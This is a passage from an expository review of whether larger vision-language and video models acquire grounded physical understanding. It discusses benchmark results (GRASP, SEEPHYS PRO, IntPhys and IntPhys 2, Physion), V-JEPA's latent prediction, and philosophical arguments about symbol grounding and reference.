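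They explain this by saying that the language model contributes mainly reasoning. When they swapped in two other vision encoders, more reasoning text still improved performance on reasoning-heavy visual tasks in much the same way. Performance on tasks that depend on perceiving details varied with the encoder and fell most when they removed perception examples from the visual training. A larger language model might therefore get better at working out that a ball can't have passed a barrier, but not much better at seeing the barrier.

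This division is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is thin. Average scores across the mixtures in Han and colleagues' search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed. Zhao and colleagues found that one training run per setting can be misleading for language models. Han and colleagues also show that models can answer some visual questions from language alone, so a higher score doesn't always reflect better visual ability. All 16 benchmarks use still images, so the rise in scores with size doesn't show that a model will learn to follow events.

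### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that many failures of vision-language models are explained by reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what any reader could see or infer. For example, someone who captions a photograph of a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall. Adding more captions written this way does not fill these gaps.

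Kamath and colleagues searched several training sets for words that express spatial relations, time, counting and negation. They then checked samples by hand, because these words can have other meanings, as "right" does in "right of way". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, they estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe a visible spatial relation and 0.2% a relation in time. By comparison, 3.2% of captions contain the word "black".

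They next tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training data. Versions trained with more computation did no better on spatial or temporal questions and only slightly better on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The spatial questions asked whether one object was on, under, left of or right of another, and the largest versions did no better on them than the smallest.

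The results for models that answer in words are more mixed. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Spatial | Temporal | Counting | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 72.5 | 47.3 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 28.4 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 80.5 | 83.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 56.1 |

The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher on spatial relations, an exception to the claim that size doesn't help. Having many training examples isn't enough to explain the gain. Spatial language is far more common in LLaVA's training data than in LAION, but counting language was at least as common in LLaVA's data, and the counting score barely changed with size.

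Two models with 7 billion parameters beat the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on every test. Molmo's developers had asked the people who described its training images to mention positions and counts, but Molmo also differs from LLaVA in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the captions. Kamath and colleagues came closer to isolating this effect in a smaller experiment, in which they gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA about 26,000 more training examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of ordinary examples, it rose to only 50.7%.

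People can supply the missing information if asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Only 2% of the captions mentioned relations in time when people followed an existing dataset's instructions, compared with 44% when the researchers asked for them.

But their title claims more than their evidence supports. The OpenCLIP models have at most somewhat over a billion parameters, so extrapolating to models hundreds of times larger is risky. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 97.0% on temporal ones, but only 64.7% on negation. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show whether it overcame the gaps through size, better captions or something else. The study does show that enlarging a model and its caption collection, without changing what the captions mention, worked badly over the range tested.

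Learning from pictures doesn't necessarily enable a model to infer what a sentence leaves unsaid either. A nail being hammered into a wall is presumably horizontal, and people who read about one tend to recognise a picture of a nail faster if the nail in it is horizontal. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted this test for ImageBind, a model that relates text to images, sound and other data. They checked whether its representation of a sentence was closer to that of the matching picture or sound than to that of the mismatching one.

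ImageBind was sensitive to implied shape and colour but not to orientation, apparent size or loudness. A model needs both orientation and apparent size to follow an object as it turns or moves away. The test had only 24 sets of items for orientation, so it could have missed a small effect. Jones and colleagues also tested three versions of CLIP, the kind of model that OpenCLIP reproduces. All three were sensitive to shape, but only the largest, with a billion parameters, was sensitive to colour. That version had also trained on about five times as many image–caption pairs as the others. ViLT, a model of a different design, predicted people's responses to shape better than CLIP did, despite far less training data.

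### What "larger" means

When Jassim and colleagues proposed in 2023 that size alone might be enough, their largest video models had 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 and 540 billion for PaLM. By 2025, Ballout and colleagues could test open models with 72 billion and 78 billion parameters on the same clips. By 2026, the Qwen3.5 family included a model that accepts video and has 397 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3.

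But that model's full name is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and the "A17B" means that it uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time. The largest Qwen3-VL works the same way. In such models, many layers are divided into separate blocks, and a small part of the network selects a few blocks for each token. The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store, and the active number largely determines how much computation each token receives. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. So this video-capable model has more parameters than GPT-3 in total but uses only about a tenth as many for each token.

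Which count matters for physical reasoning is not obvious. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, tested four Qwen3.5 models on questions about real and AI-generated videos. Some questions concerned what was visible, such as where objects were or how the camera moved. Others required reasoning, such as predicting what would happen next. The averages were as follows, with accuracy in per cent:

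| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | 55.6 | 53.6 |

The 27-billion-parameter model has the fewest total parameters of the four, but all of them are active. It scored slightly higher than two models with larger totals and lower than the 397-billion-parameter model, which has fewer active parameters. Neither total nor active parameter count matches the order of the four models' scores, and most of the differences are small.

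The strongest models can't be compared by size because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their sizes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest reasoning average in the study, 67.9%, ten points above Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Sol scored 62.7%, nearly 13 points above GPT-5.2. These gains are good evidence that video models have improved, but they don't show why, since outsiders can't tell whether the newer models are larger.

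Other model families besides Qwen3-VL also grow mainly in their language models. Ballout and colleagues list each encoder's feature width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent a patch of a frame. In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder's width is 1,280 at 3, 7 and 72 billion total parameters, while the language model's width grows from 2,048 to 8,192. In LLaVA-OneVision, the encoder's width stays at 1,152 from half a billion parameters to 72 billion.

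The largest Qwen2.5-VL uses the same number of values to describe each patch as the smallest, though equal width doesn't prove that their encoders are identical. If the encoder fails to register the edge of a barrier, a language model 24 times larger can't recover it. In InternVL 2.5, the vision features are 1,024 wide in the versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters and 3,200 wide in the one with 78 billion. Comparing its largest version with the others therefore changes both vision and language, whereas comparing sizes of Qwen2.5-VL mostly tests what a bigger language model adds.

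### The same problem in words and in pictures

A good way to separate physical knowledge from vision is to give a model the same problem as text and in visual form. Jassim and colleagues did this on a small scale by replacing GRASP's clips with descriptions. In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did it for 1,000 physics problems, mostly the kind found in textbooks and exams.

Each problem has four versions with the same answer. The first is entirely in words. In the next, a diagram shows the structure, such as how the parts of a circuit connect, while the text still gives the values. Then the values and labels move into the diagram as well. In the last version, even the question is handwritten inside the image. These are some of the results, in per cent:

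| | Words only | Structure in image | Values in image too | Everything in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.0 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.3 | 47.8 | 37.8 | 35.4 |

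The students did slightly better with diagrams, while the models lost more than 13 points on average. The largest single drop came when the values moved into the image and a model had to connect each mass or voltage with the right object. GPT-5.4 solved the image versions of only 65% of the problems it had solved in words. Some of that loss probably comes from randomness in its answers, but a lack of physical knowledge can't explain the rest, because the physics was the same. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost much less, which suggests that the gap is not a fixed feature of these models.

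A model's text score can be a misleading guide to its visual performance. The Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did much better than the one with 9 billion on the text version, but worse on all three versions with images. The smaller model's low text score is strange, though, and may have more to do with how it answered than with gaps in its knowledge.

Training on visual physics problems can raise a model's test score without improving its vision. Xiang and colleagues hid every image during training and rewarded models for correct answers. The models still became more accurate on test problems with visible images, apparently because they had learned from patterns in the wording of the training problems.

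Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, compared diagrams with captions that people had written for them. If a model fails with the diagram and succeeds with the caption, its difficulty was probably in reading the diagram. The results, in per cent, differ sharply between physics and geometry:

| Model | Physics, diagram | Physics, caption | Geometry, diagram | Geometry, caption |
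|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.0 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 39.2 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 26.2 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 27.0 | 28.7 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.0 | 22.2 | 32.8 | 52.2 |

In geometry, captions helped the open models a lot. In physics, they raised Gemini's score by 18 points and the other models' scores by about four at most. Of the physics problems that Gemini had failed with the diagram, it solved 61% with the caption, while the other models solved between 7% and 19%. Gemini evidently failed in physics mainly because it had trouble reading diagrams, while the other models would have failed most of those problems even without having to read one. These results may still overstate how many failures were due to vision, because a person who writes a caption has already decided which parts of the diagram matter.

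Static diagrams are only an indirect guide to video, where a model also has to track changes over time. But the captions allow a check on size. With captions, a model doesn't have to interpret the diagram itself, so a larger language model should score higher if it reasons better about physics. Qwen2.5-VL scored 28.7% on physics with captions at both 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

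## The case that the training task matters more than size

The language models compared so far learned mainly by predicting text. Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta think a different task teaches a model more about how objects behave. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, they argue that a model can learn intuitive physics by predicting missing parts of videos, as long as it predicts them in a learned representation rather than in pixels.

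Words leave out too much, such as whether a barrier stood in the ball's way, while pixels include too much. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the grain of the table and the exact edge of every shadow, most of which has no bearing on where the ball goes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that a loss on pixels directly rewards a model for preserving visual detail. A model that predicts its own representation can drop whatever it can't predict and, ideally, keep what it can, such as the ball's shape and path, but nothing in the task requires it to keep those things in particular.

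Garrido and colleagues were also addressing an older dispute over whether basic knowledge of objects has to be innate. Some psychologists hold that infants have innate systems for representing objects, known as core knowledge, and some earlier AI models had a comparable structure built in by hand. If a general-purpose network can learn the same expectations from ordinary video, then a machine, at least, doesn't need that structure built in.

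### How V-JEPA works

Their model is V-JEPA, short for Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture. Its training goes roughly as follows:

1. The program takes a three-second clip of 16 frames and cuts it into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep.
2. It masks large blocks of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. An encoder turns the patches that remain visible into lists of numbers, the representation.
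4. A smaller network, the predictor, uses these lists to predict the lists for the hidden patches.
5. Another encoder receives the complete clip and produces the actual lists for the hidden patches. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the gap between prediction and target.

The encoder that produces the targets is a slowly updated average of the encoder being trained. Without this or a similar safeguard, the network could reduce the gap to zero by giving every patch the same numbers, and it would learn nothing. The training needs no captions or labels, and the videos come from ordinary collections of cooking tutorials, sports and similar footage.

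To test the model, the researchers stop training and give it only the first few frames of a window of video. The predictor then predicts the representation of the frames that follow, and they compare this with the representation of what actually followed:

surprise = ‖ predicted representation − observed representation ‖

The bars mean the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers, ignoring their signs. For a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an observation of (0.3, 0.5), surprise is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers slide the window along the video and average the surprise values. In a matched pair, the model counts as correct if the impossible video has the higher average.

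A violation raises average surprise only slightly. In one set of tests of whether objects persist when hidden, the average was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, while scores within each group typically varied by 0.012 to 0.016. A busy possible scene can therefore easily produce more surprise than a simple impossible one. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two videos differ only in the violation. The researchers found that the highest surprise at any moment worked better than the average for judging a video by itself.

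### V-JEPA's scores

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys has simulated scenes that test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. InfLevel has real filmed scenes, and GRASP is the source of the simulated clips described earlier. On each benchmark, the model had to pick the impossible video from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

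V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only marginally better than untrained networks on these benchmarks. Untrained networks are a better baseline here than random guessing, because some video pairs differ in irrelevant ways that even an untrained network responds to.

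The paper is inconsistent about which Qwen2-VL it tested. The main text mostly refers to the 7-billion-parameter version, but the detailed results and settings are labelled 72B. Either way, Qwen2-VL was many times larger than V-JEPA, whose biggest version has an encoder of about 630 million parameters.

The overall scores conceal big differences between kinds of event. The researchers trained a mid-sized V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the GRASP properties on which it did significantly better, with accuracy in per cent:

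| Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than an untrained network on colour constancy, collision or solidity. Solidity is the principle that objects can't pass through each other, which is what the ball and barrier example tests. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and contacts may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's frame rate. So "98% on intuitive physics" is misleading, because the figure covers only three properties in simple scenes, and none of them concerns how objects affect each other.

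### Smaller models and less video

The same study varied one factor at a time, which most comparisons in this debate do not do. A V-JEPA with only 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys, while the smaller Qwen2-VL, which is about 60 times as large, did little better than chance. This is the kind of evidence against the size-alone hypothesis that the opening section described.

The amount of video mattered little. When the researchers cut the largest training collection from 15 years of footage to 128 hours, repeating videos so that total training stayed the same, accuracy remained above 70% on every IntPhys property. The kind of video mattered more, since training only on short clips of simple hand actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, left the model's accuracy close to chance.

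The form of the masking hardly mattered either. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points. Hiding the end of the clip as well slightly lowered the score, even though it makes training more like the test. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the key is predicting in a learned representation, regardless of the details.

But size did help, and it helped most when the test was hard. On the private IntPhys test set, they compared a "Large" V-JEPA, with an encoder of about 300 million parameters, with a "Huge" one about twice that size. The table gives error rates in per cent, using average surprise for pairs and maximum surprise for single videos:

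| Test | V-JEPA Large | V-JEPA Huge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, pairs | 1.4 | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| Shape, pairs | 3.1 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Continuity, pairs | 2.0 | 0.1 | 30.0 |
| Permanence, single videos | 40.0 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Shape, single videos | 41.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 |
| Continuity, single videos | 41.6 | 29.7 | 38.0 |

The larger model had almost no room to improve on pairs of videos. On single videos, where guessing would score 50%, the smaller model was not far from chance and the larger one beat people. The two models may also have had different training videos, so the gap might not be entirely due to size. Still, it suggests that looking only at the easier paired version of the test would lead someone to underestimate how much size contributes once the training task is right.

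### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers tested V-JEPA and the language models differently. For V-JEPA, they read a number from inside the model. For Qwen2-VL and Gemini, they put both videos in the prompt and asked which one broke the laws of physics. A language model could contain the relevant information and still give the wrong answer. Gemini also did not choose a video about 10–15% of the time, for instance answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted each of these responses as an error.

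The researchers partly dealt with this for Qwen2-VL by looking at the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". These were often near 50–50, so the problem was not simply that a slight preference for the right answer was lost when the model put its answer into words. But the probability of an answer is a different measure from prediction error on the video. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) proposes a benchmark, IntPhys-X, whose pairs combine sound with video and need no language interface, so that latent predictors and multimodal language models can be tested on the same items.

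Another objection is that the researchers chose V-JEPA's settings using the test videos. V-JEPA's surprise depends on how many frames it receives as context, and for each property they reported the context length that gave the highest score on those videos. They did this for every method. With one context length for all properties, V-JEPA scored lower but still did better than chance. As the researchers acknowledge, the headline figures are best read as its performance with favourable settings.

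VideoMAEv2 is the fairer comparison, since its surprise is measured from prediction error, as V-JEPA's is. Its weak result is therefore better evidence that the training task matters than the language models' results are, although its training data also differed. But Bordes and colleagues later ran Cosmos-4B, a model built to generate video, on the original IntPhys, and it scored 85.4%. They class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because it predicts in a compressed code designed for reconstructing the picture. Unlike VideoMAEv2, however, it learns by predicting future frames. Perhaps predicting the future matters more than avoiding pixel prediction, or perhaps the 4 billion parameters helped. Either way, the claim that only V-JEPA's kind of representation works is too strong.

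### What surprise measures

Even a correct surprise score may have little to do with physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this by rendering a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, with two endings for each scene. In one the ball stops at the height of the platform, and in the other it keeps falling. The first ending is physically possible only if there is a platform, and the second only if there is a gap.

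V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, produced higher average surprise when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform, which is correct over a gap but wrong over a platform. When Hristov and colleagues used a single cut-off to classify the videos, accuracy was 80.7% over gaps and 27.1% over platforms. Someone who had tested only the gaps would have concluded that the model understood support.

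This is one artificial scene, and it tests solidity, on which the original V-JEPA had already shown no clear gain. But other results point the same way. In realistic videos of physical interactions, repeating one frame for the whole clip often raised V-JEPA 2's surprise, and changing the colours throughout lowered it. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a newer latent predictor whose surprise rose when researchers teleported objects in three simple simulated environments. Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raised that model's error, although the physics was unchanged.

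*Probing Where Surprise Happens* checked whether the extra error appears in the part of the picture where the violation happens. For a V-JEPA early in training on video from infants' head cameras, scoring the whole picture and scoring only the relevant patches led to different conclusions on 28.7% of pairs. By the end of training, that had fallen to about 11%. But for another model trained on children's video, accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54% when only the relevant patches counted, which means much of its apparent success had come from elsewhere in the picture.

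This means V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys may not carry over to scenes where the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. It doesn't show that the score is an artefact. The videos in each IntPhys pair match closely, and untrained networks score near 50% on them.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the V-JEPA study, built IntPhys 2 because the original IntPhys had become too easy. The new benchmark has 1,416 videos in realistic scenes with shadows and complex backgrounds. Objects disappear from view in every scene, sometimes because the camera turns away, and they stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The designers keep the answers to 344 videos private, so developers can only get a score on those by submitting to Meta's leaderboard.

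The results were a setback for latent prediction. These are accuracies in per cent, with 50% for guessing:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

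V-JEPA's lead of almost 40 points over VideoMAEv2 disappeared. V-JEPA 2 scored highest of the models, but it was only two points ahead of Gemini, a multimodal language model, and nearly 40 behind people. The main-set scores also overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues typically ran each one about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. When the predictive models had to judge videos one at a time, as people did, they scored even closer to chance.

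The most obvious explanation is limited memory. V-JEPA handles clips of three or four seconds, but an IntPhys 2 video lasts about ten. If a ball is out of view for longer than the model's window, the model has no record that it existed. Neither a larger encoder nor a better training task would fix that. Bordes and colleagues offer this as one factor among several, and it can't be the only problem with the language models, because most of them did worse when they received more frames.

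In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of training video was to blame for poor performance. They trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three young children, which they considered closer than online tutorials to what infants learn from. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials and 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video. A VideoMAE trained on the children's recordings to fill in missing pixels scored 53%.

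Using over ten thousand times more video therefore made no visible difference to the score. Neither did changing the training task, which is some evidence against LeCun's side of the argument. Su and colleagues suspect that models may need data about an agent's own movements as well as video. But when every model scores close to chance, the test can't show much about whether the data or the training task matters. If all the models fail because they lack memory, more data and a better task would both look useless even if they were helping.

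### Scores from 2026

Newer models have not done much better when asked directly. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-8B, and all scored between 48% and 50% on both IntPhys 2 and GRASP's intuitive-physics videos. InternVL3.5-8B is about the size of the smaller models in the original GRASP study, so about two years of other improvements had not raised performance much at that size. None of the four is among the strongest models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what those can do.

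Wang and colleagues then added help to the prompt without retraining any model. They supplied a written description of the video, a list of the events in it, and physical rules drawn from similar training examples. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 48.4% to 58.0% on GRASP and from 49.9% to 54.0% on IntPhys 2. The written description alone accounted for most of the gain on GRASP. Asking the question without this help evidently understates what some language models can do, which strengthens the earlier objection to comparing their answers with V-JEPA's surprise. Even with the help, the models remained far below people.

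Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of video models to see whether possible and impossible videos can be told apart there. If latent prediction were clearly the better teacher, V-JEPA's activity should be the most informative. The results are mixed:

- Hristov and colleagues got 57.9% from V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% from VideoMAE2 on IntPhys 2, a modest advantage for latent prediction.
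- *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that every model it tested on IntPhys 2 scored between roughly 55% and 68%, with video generators about level with V-JEPA 2.
- Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found VideoMAE ahead on IntPhys 2 and V-JEPA ahead on the near-identical video pairs of Krojer and colleagues.

Punzo and colleagues scored IntPhys 2 strictly, counting a scene only if a model ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones. Random ranking would achieve this one time in six. VideoMAE got 73.9% and V-JEPA 2 got 66.0%, but there were only 51 test scenes and the scores varied a lot between runs. Most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of the same size were not statistically significant, and larger versions of the same model weren't consistently better. These results don't show that size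 matters more than the training task, but they make it hard to maintain the simple version of LeCun's view, that latent prediction is always better.

### Human-level accuracy with different mistakes

V-JEPA 2 outperformed two other models of the same size on Physion, a benchmark of simulated scenes with falling, rolling and colliding objects. The task is to predict whether two marked objects will touch, given only about the first second and a half of the video. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, trained probes on all three models, each with about 307 million parameters. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2%, close to the human average of 74.2%. VideoMAEv2 scored 67.7%, and DINOv2, which learned from still images and processes each frame separately, scored 66.9%.

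This is some of the better evidence that the training task matters, because size can't explain a lead of more than five points between equally large models. However, their training data also differed. DINOv2's score is also a reason for caution about the test, since the model never learned from video but came within about six points of V-JEPA 2.

Li and colleagues then compared which videos V-JEPA 2 and people got wrong. About 100 people had judged each video, so the researchers split them into two random halves and compared the majority answers. The halves disagreed on 4.8% of videos, whereas V-JEPA 2 and the human majority disagreed on 26.4%. Two judges with accuracies of 73% and 74% would disagree on roughly 39% if their mistakes were unrelated. The model therefore shares some of its mistakes with people, but far fewer than people share with each other.

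The differences follow a pattern. These are some of the accuracies by type of scene, in per cent:

| Scene | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Collision | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 |

People did better at dominoes, which requires following a chain of causes, and V-JEPA 2 did better at linking, which depends more on the shape and arrangement of the objects. (Li and colleagues warn that the rolling scenes contain some rendering problems.) On the videos that most people got wrong, people averaged 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%. The model was at chance on these videos, while people were consistently misled by them, so its higher score does not show a better grasp of physics.

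Li and colleagues think the models rely on regularities in the visible scene, while people mentally simulate, or do something like it, what comes next. In support of this, V-JEPA 2's predictions differed from people's on only 10.5% of the few videos in which the contact had already begun when the clip stopped, compared with 26.8% of the rest. This is suggestive, but the model might contain a better forecast than the probe could extract. Li and colleagues also tested nothing above about 300 million parameters, so a much larger latent predictor might make mistakes more like people's.

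## The case that grounding needs action

The models compared so far learned mostly from existing text, pictures and videos, and none of them could push a ball to see what it did. Su and colleagues suspected that this inability to act holds models back. Philosophers and language researchers had argued for versions of the same view before video language models existed. If they are right, adding parameters won't produce grounding, and some of them think adding video won't either.

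### From the dictionary to the frisbee

Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition they look up consists of more Chinese words, which they also have to look up. Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, used this example to argue that if a program manipulates symbols according to their shapes and connects them only to other symbols, any meaning they have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A larger dictionary wouldn't help the learner, and on this argument adding parameters wouldn't ground a model's symbols either.

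Harnad's 1990 argument is about reference and has less to do with action than people often assume. He proposed grounding the names of categories in sensory representations, such as images and the features that distinguish one category from another. He thought neural networks might be good at learning these features. A video language model does something like this when it connects "ball" to patterns in the frames, so the argument counts much more against text-only models than against video ones.

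Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar worry to language models. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable, pretends to be one of them and answers the other's messages, although it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. The argument behind the story runs roughly like this:

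1. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate by it.
2. A language model learns only from the pieces of language.
3. Nothing in those pieces alone fixes what people intend by them.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The octopus is already highly intelligent and is limited by what reaches it through the cable, so on this argument a larger model would do no better. But *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so the argument as stated doesn't cover a model that also learns from video. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked a practical question, such as how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, but it makes the claim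 a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong.

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argues that video isn't enough either. It sorts the sources a model can learn from into five ranked "world scopes": a curated collection of text, the written internet, perception, action and social life. Bisk and colleagues doubted that more parameters would make up for a narrow scope, because the gains from adding them were shrinking. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained 8 points but still got a quarter of the items wrong.

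For Bisk and colleagues, grounding involves acting. They accept that video would help, since it shows much that people don't bother to write down. But they expected that a model that had only watched video couldn't say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee. Such a model has never thrown anything to find out how speed and shape produce lift, and it can't test a guess by intervening.

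Proponents of this view are surely right that an agent that can intervene gets evidence that a watcher may not. If two boxes look the same and one is full of sand, a push will reveal which one it is, but hours of footage of the untouched boxes won't. However, the watcher may well be able to learn the result secondhand. Once somebody has pushed the boxes on camera, or written down what happened, a model can learn from the record. People have thrown plates and written about it, for example, and a current text model can answer the frisbee question.

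The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Spiegel, argues directly against scaling up multimodal models. Its main steps are these:

1. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. Many physical problems can't be turned into problems about symbols.
2. Training a model to predict the next token keeps only what helps the prediction. If a set of shortcuts is easier to learn than a model of the world, the model will probably learn the shortcuts.
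3. Joining a language part to a vision part and an action part doesn't solve this, because each part has its own training task and "meaning" may differ between them.
4. So general intelligence needs a system that learns by perceiving and acting together.

On this view, adding parameters would mostly give the model more shortcuts, and more video would leave the parts as separate as before. Some evidence supports the second step. Researchers found that a model trained on Othello moves had learned rules that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty if its token had not appeared before another square's token.

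But the same step also weakens the conclusion, because training by action rewards success, and a model trained this way can also learn shortcuts that earn the reward. The first step is about acting, whereas GRASP tests only whether a model can judge what it sees. A model might be unable to use a broom and still recognise that a ball can't pass through a barrier.

### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that these arguments run reference together with other things. Harnad's solution connects the word "ball" to an image of a ball, which is to say that it connects one representation to another. It doesn't explain what makes the image about balls. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

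- The state carries information about the thing through some chain of causes.
- Learning or evolution selected the state because it carries that information.

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it, because nothing selected smoke to carry that information. Some cells in the brain's visual cortex do represent edges, because evolution favoured them for responding to edges. This history also makes error possible, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

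A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it. Text connects a model to uranium in much the same way. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers reward answers that people rate as truthful. This favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

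Their account oddly implies that giving a model images or a robot body may do nothing to ground its words. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and they see nothing in that training that would favor internal states because they represent the world correctly. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's body doesn't help connect the model's words to things in the world.

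They extend the argument with a thought experiment in which an implant records everything that millions of people sense and do over their lives, and a model learns to predict the recordings. The model's words would have extremely rich links to sight, sound and movement, but these links alone wouldn't make its states refer to anything.

For video language models, this means that how a model was trained matters more than what kind of input it takes. A model's words can plausibly refer to things in the world if developers fine-tuned it to answer questions about videos truthfully, but not if it has only matched clips to captions. Size matters at most indirectly, by allowing a model to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this kind of learning as another possible source of reference, and noted in 2023 that only the largest models could do it.

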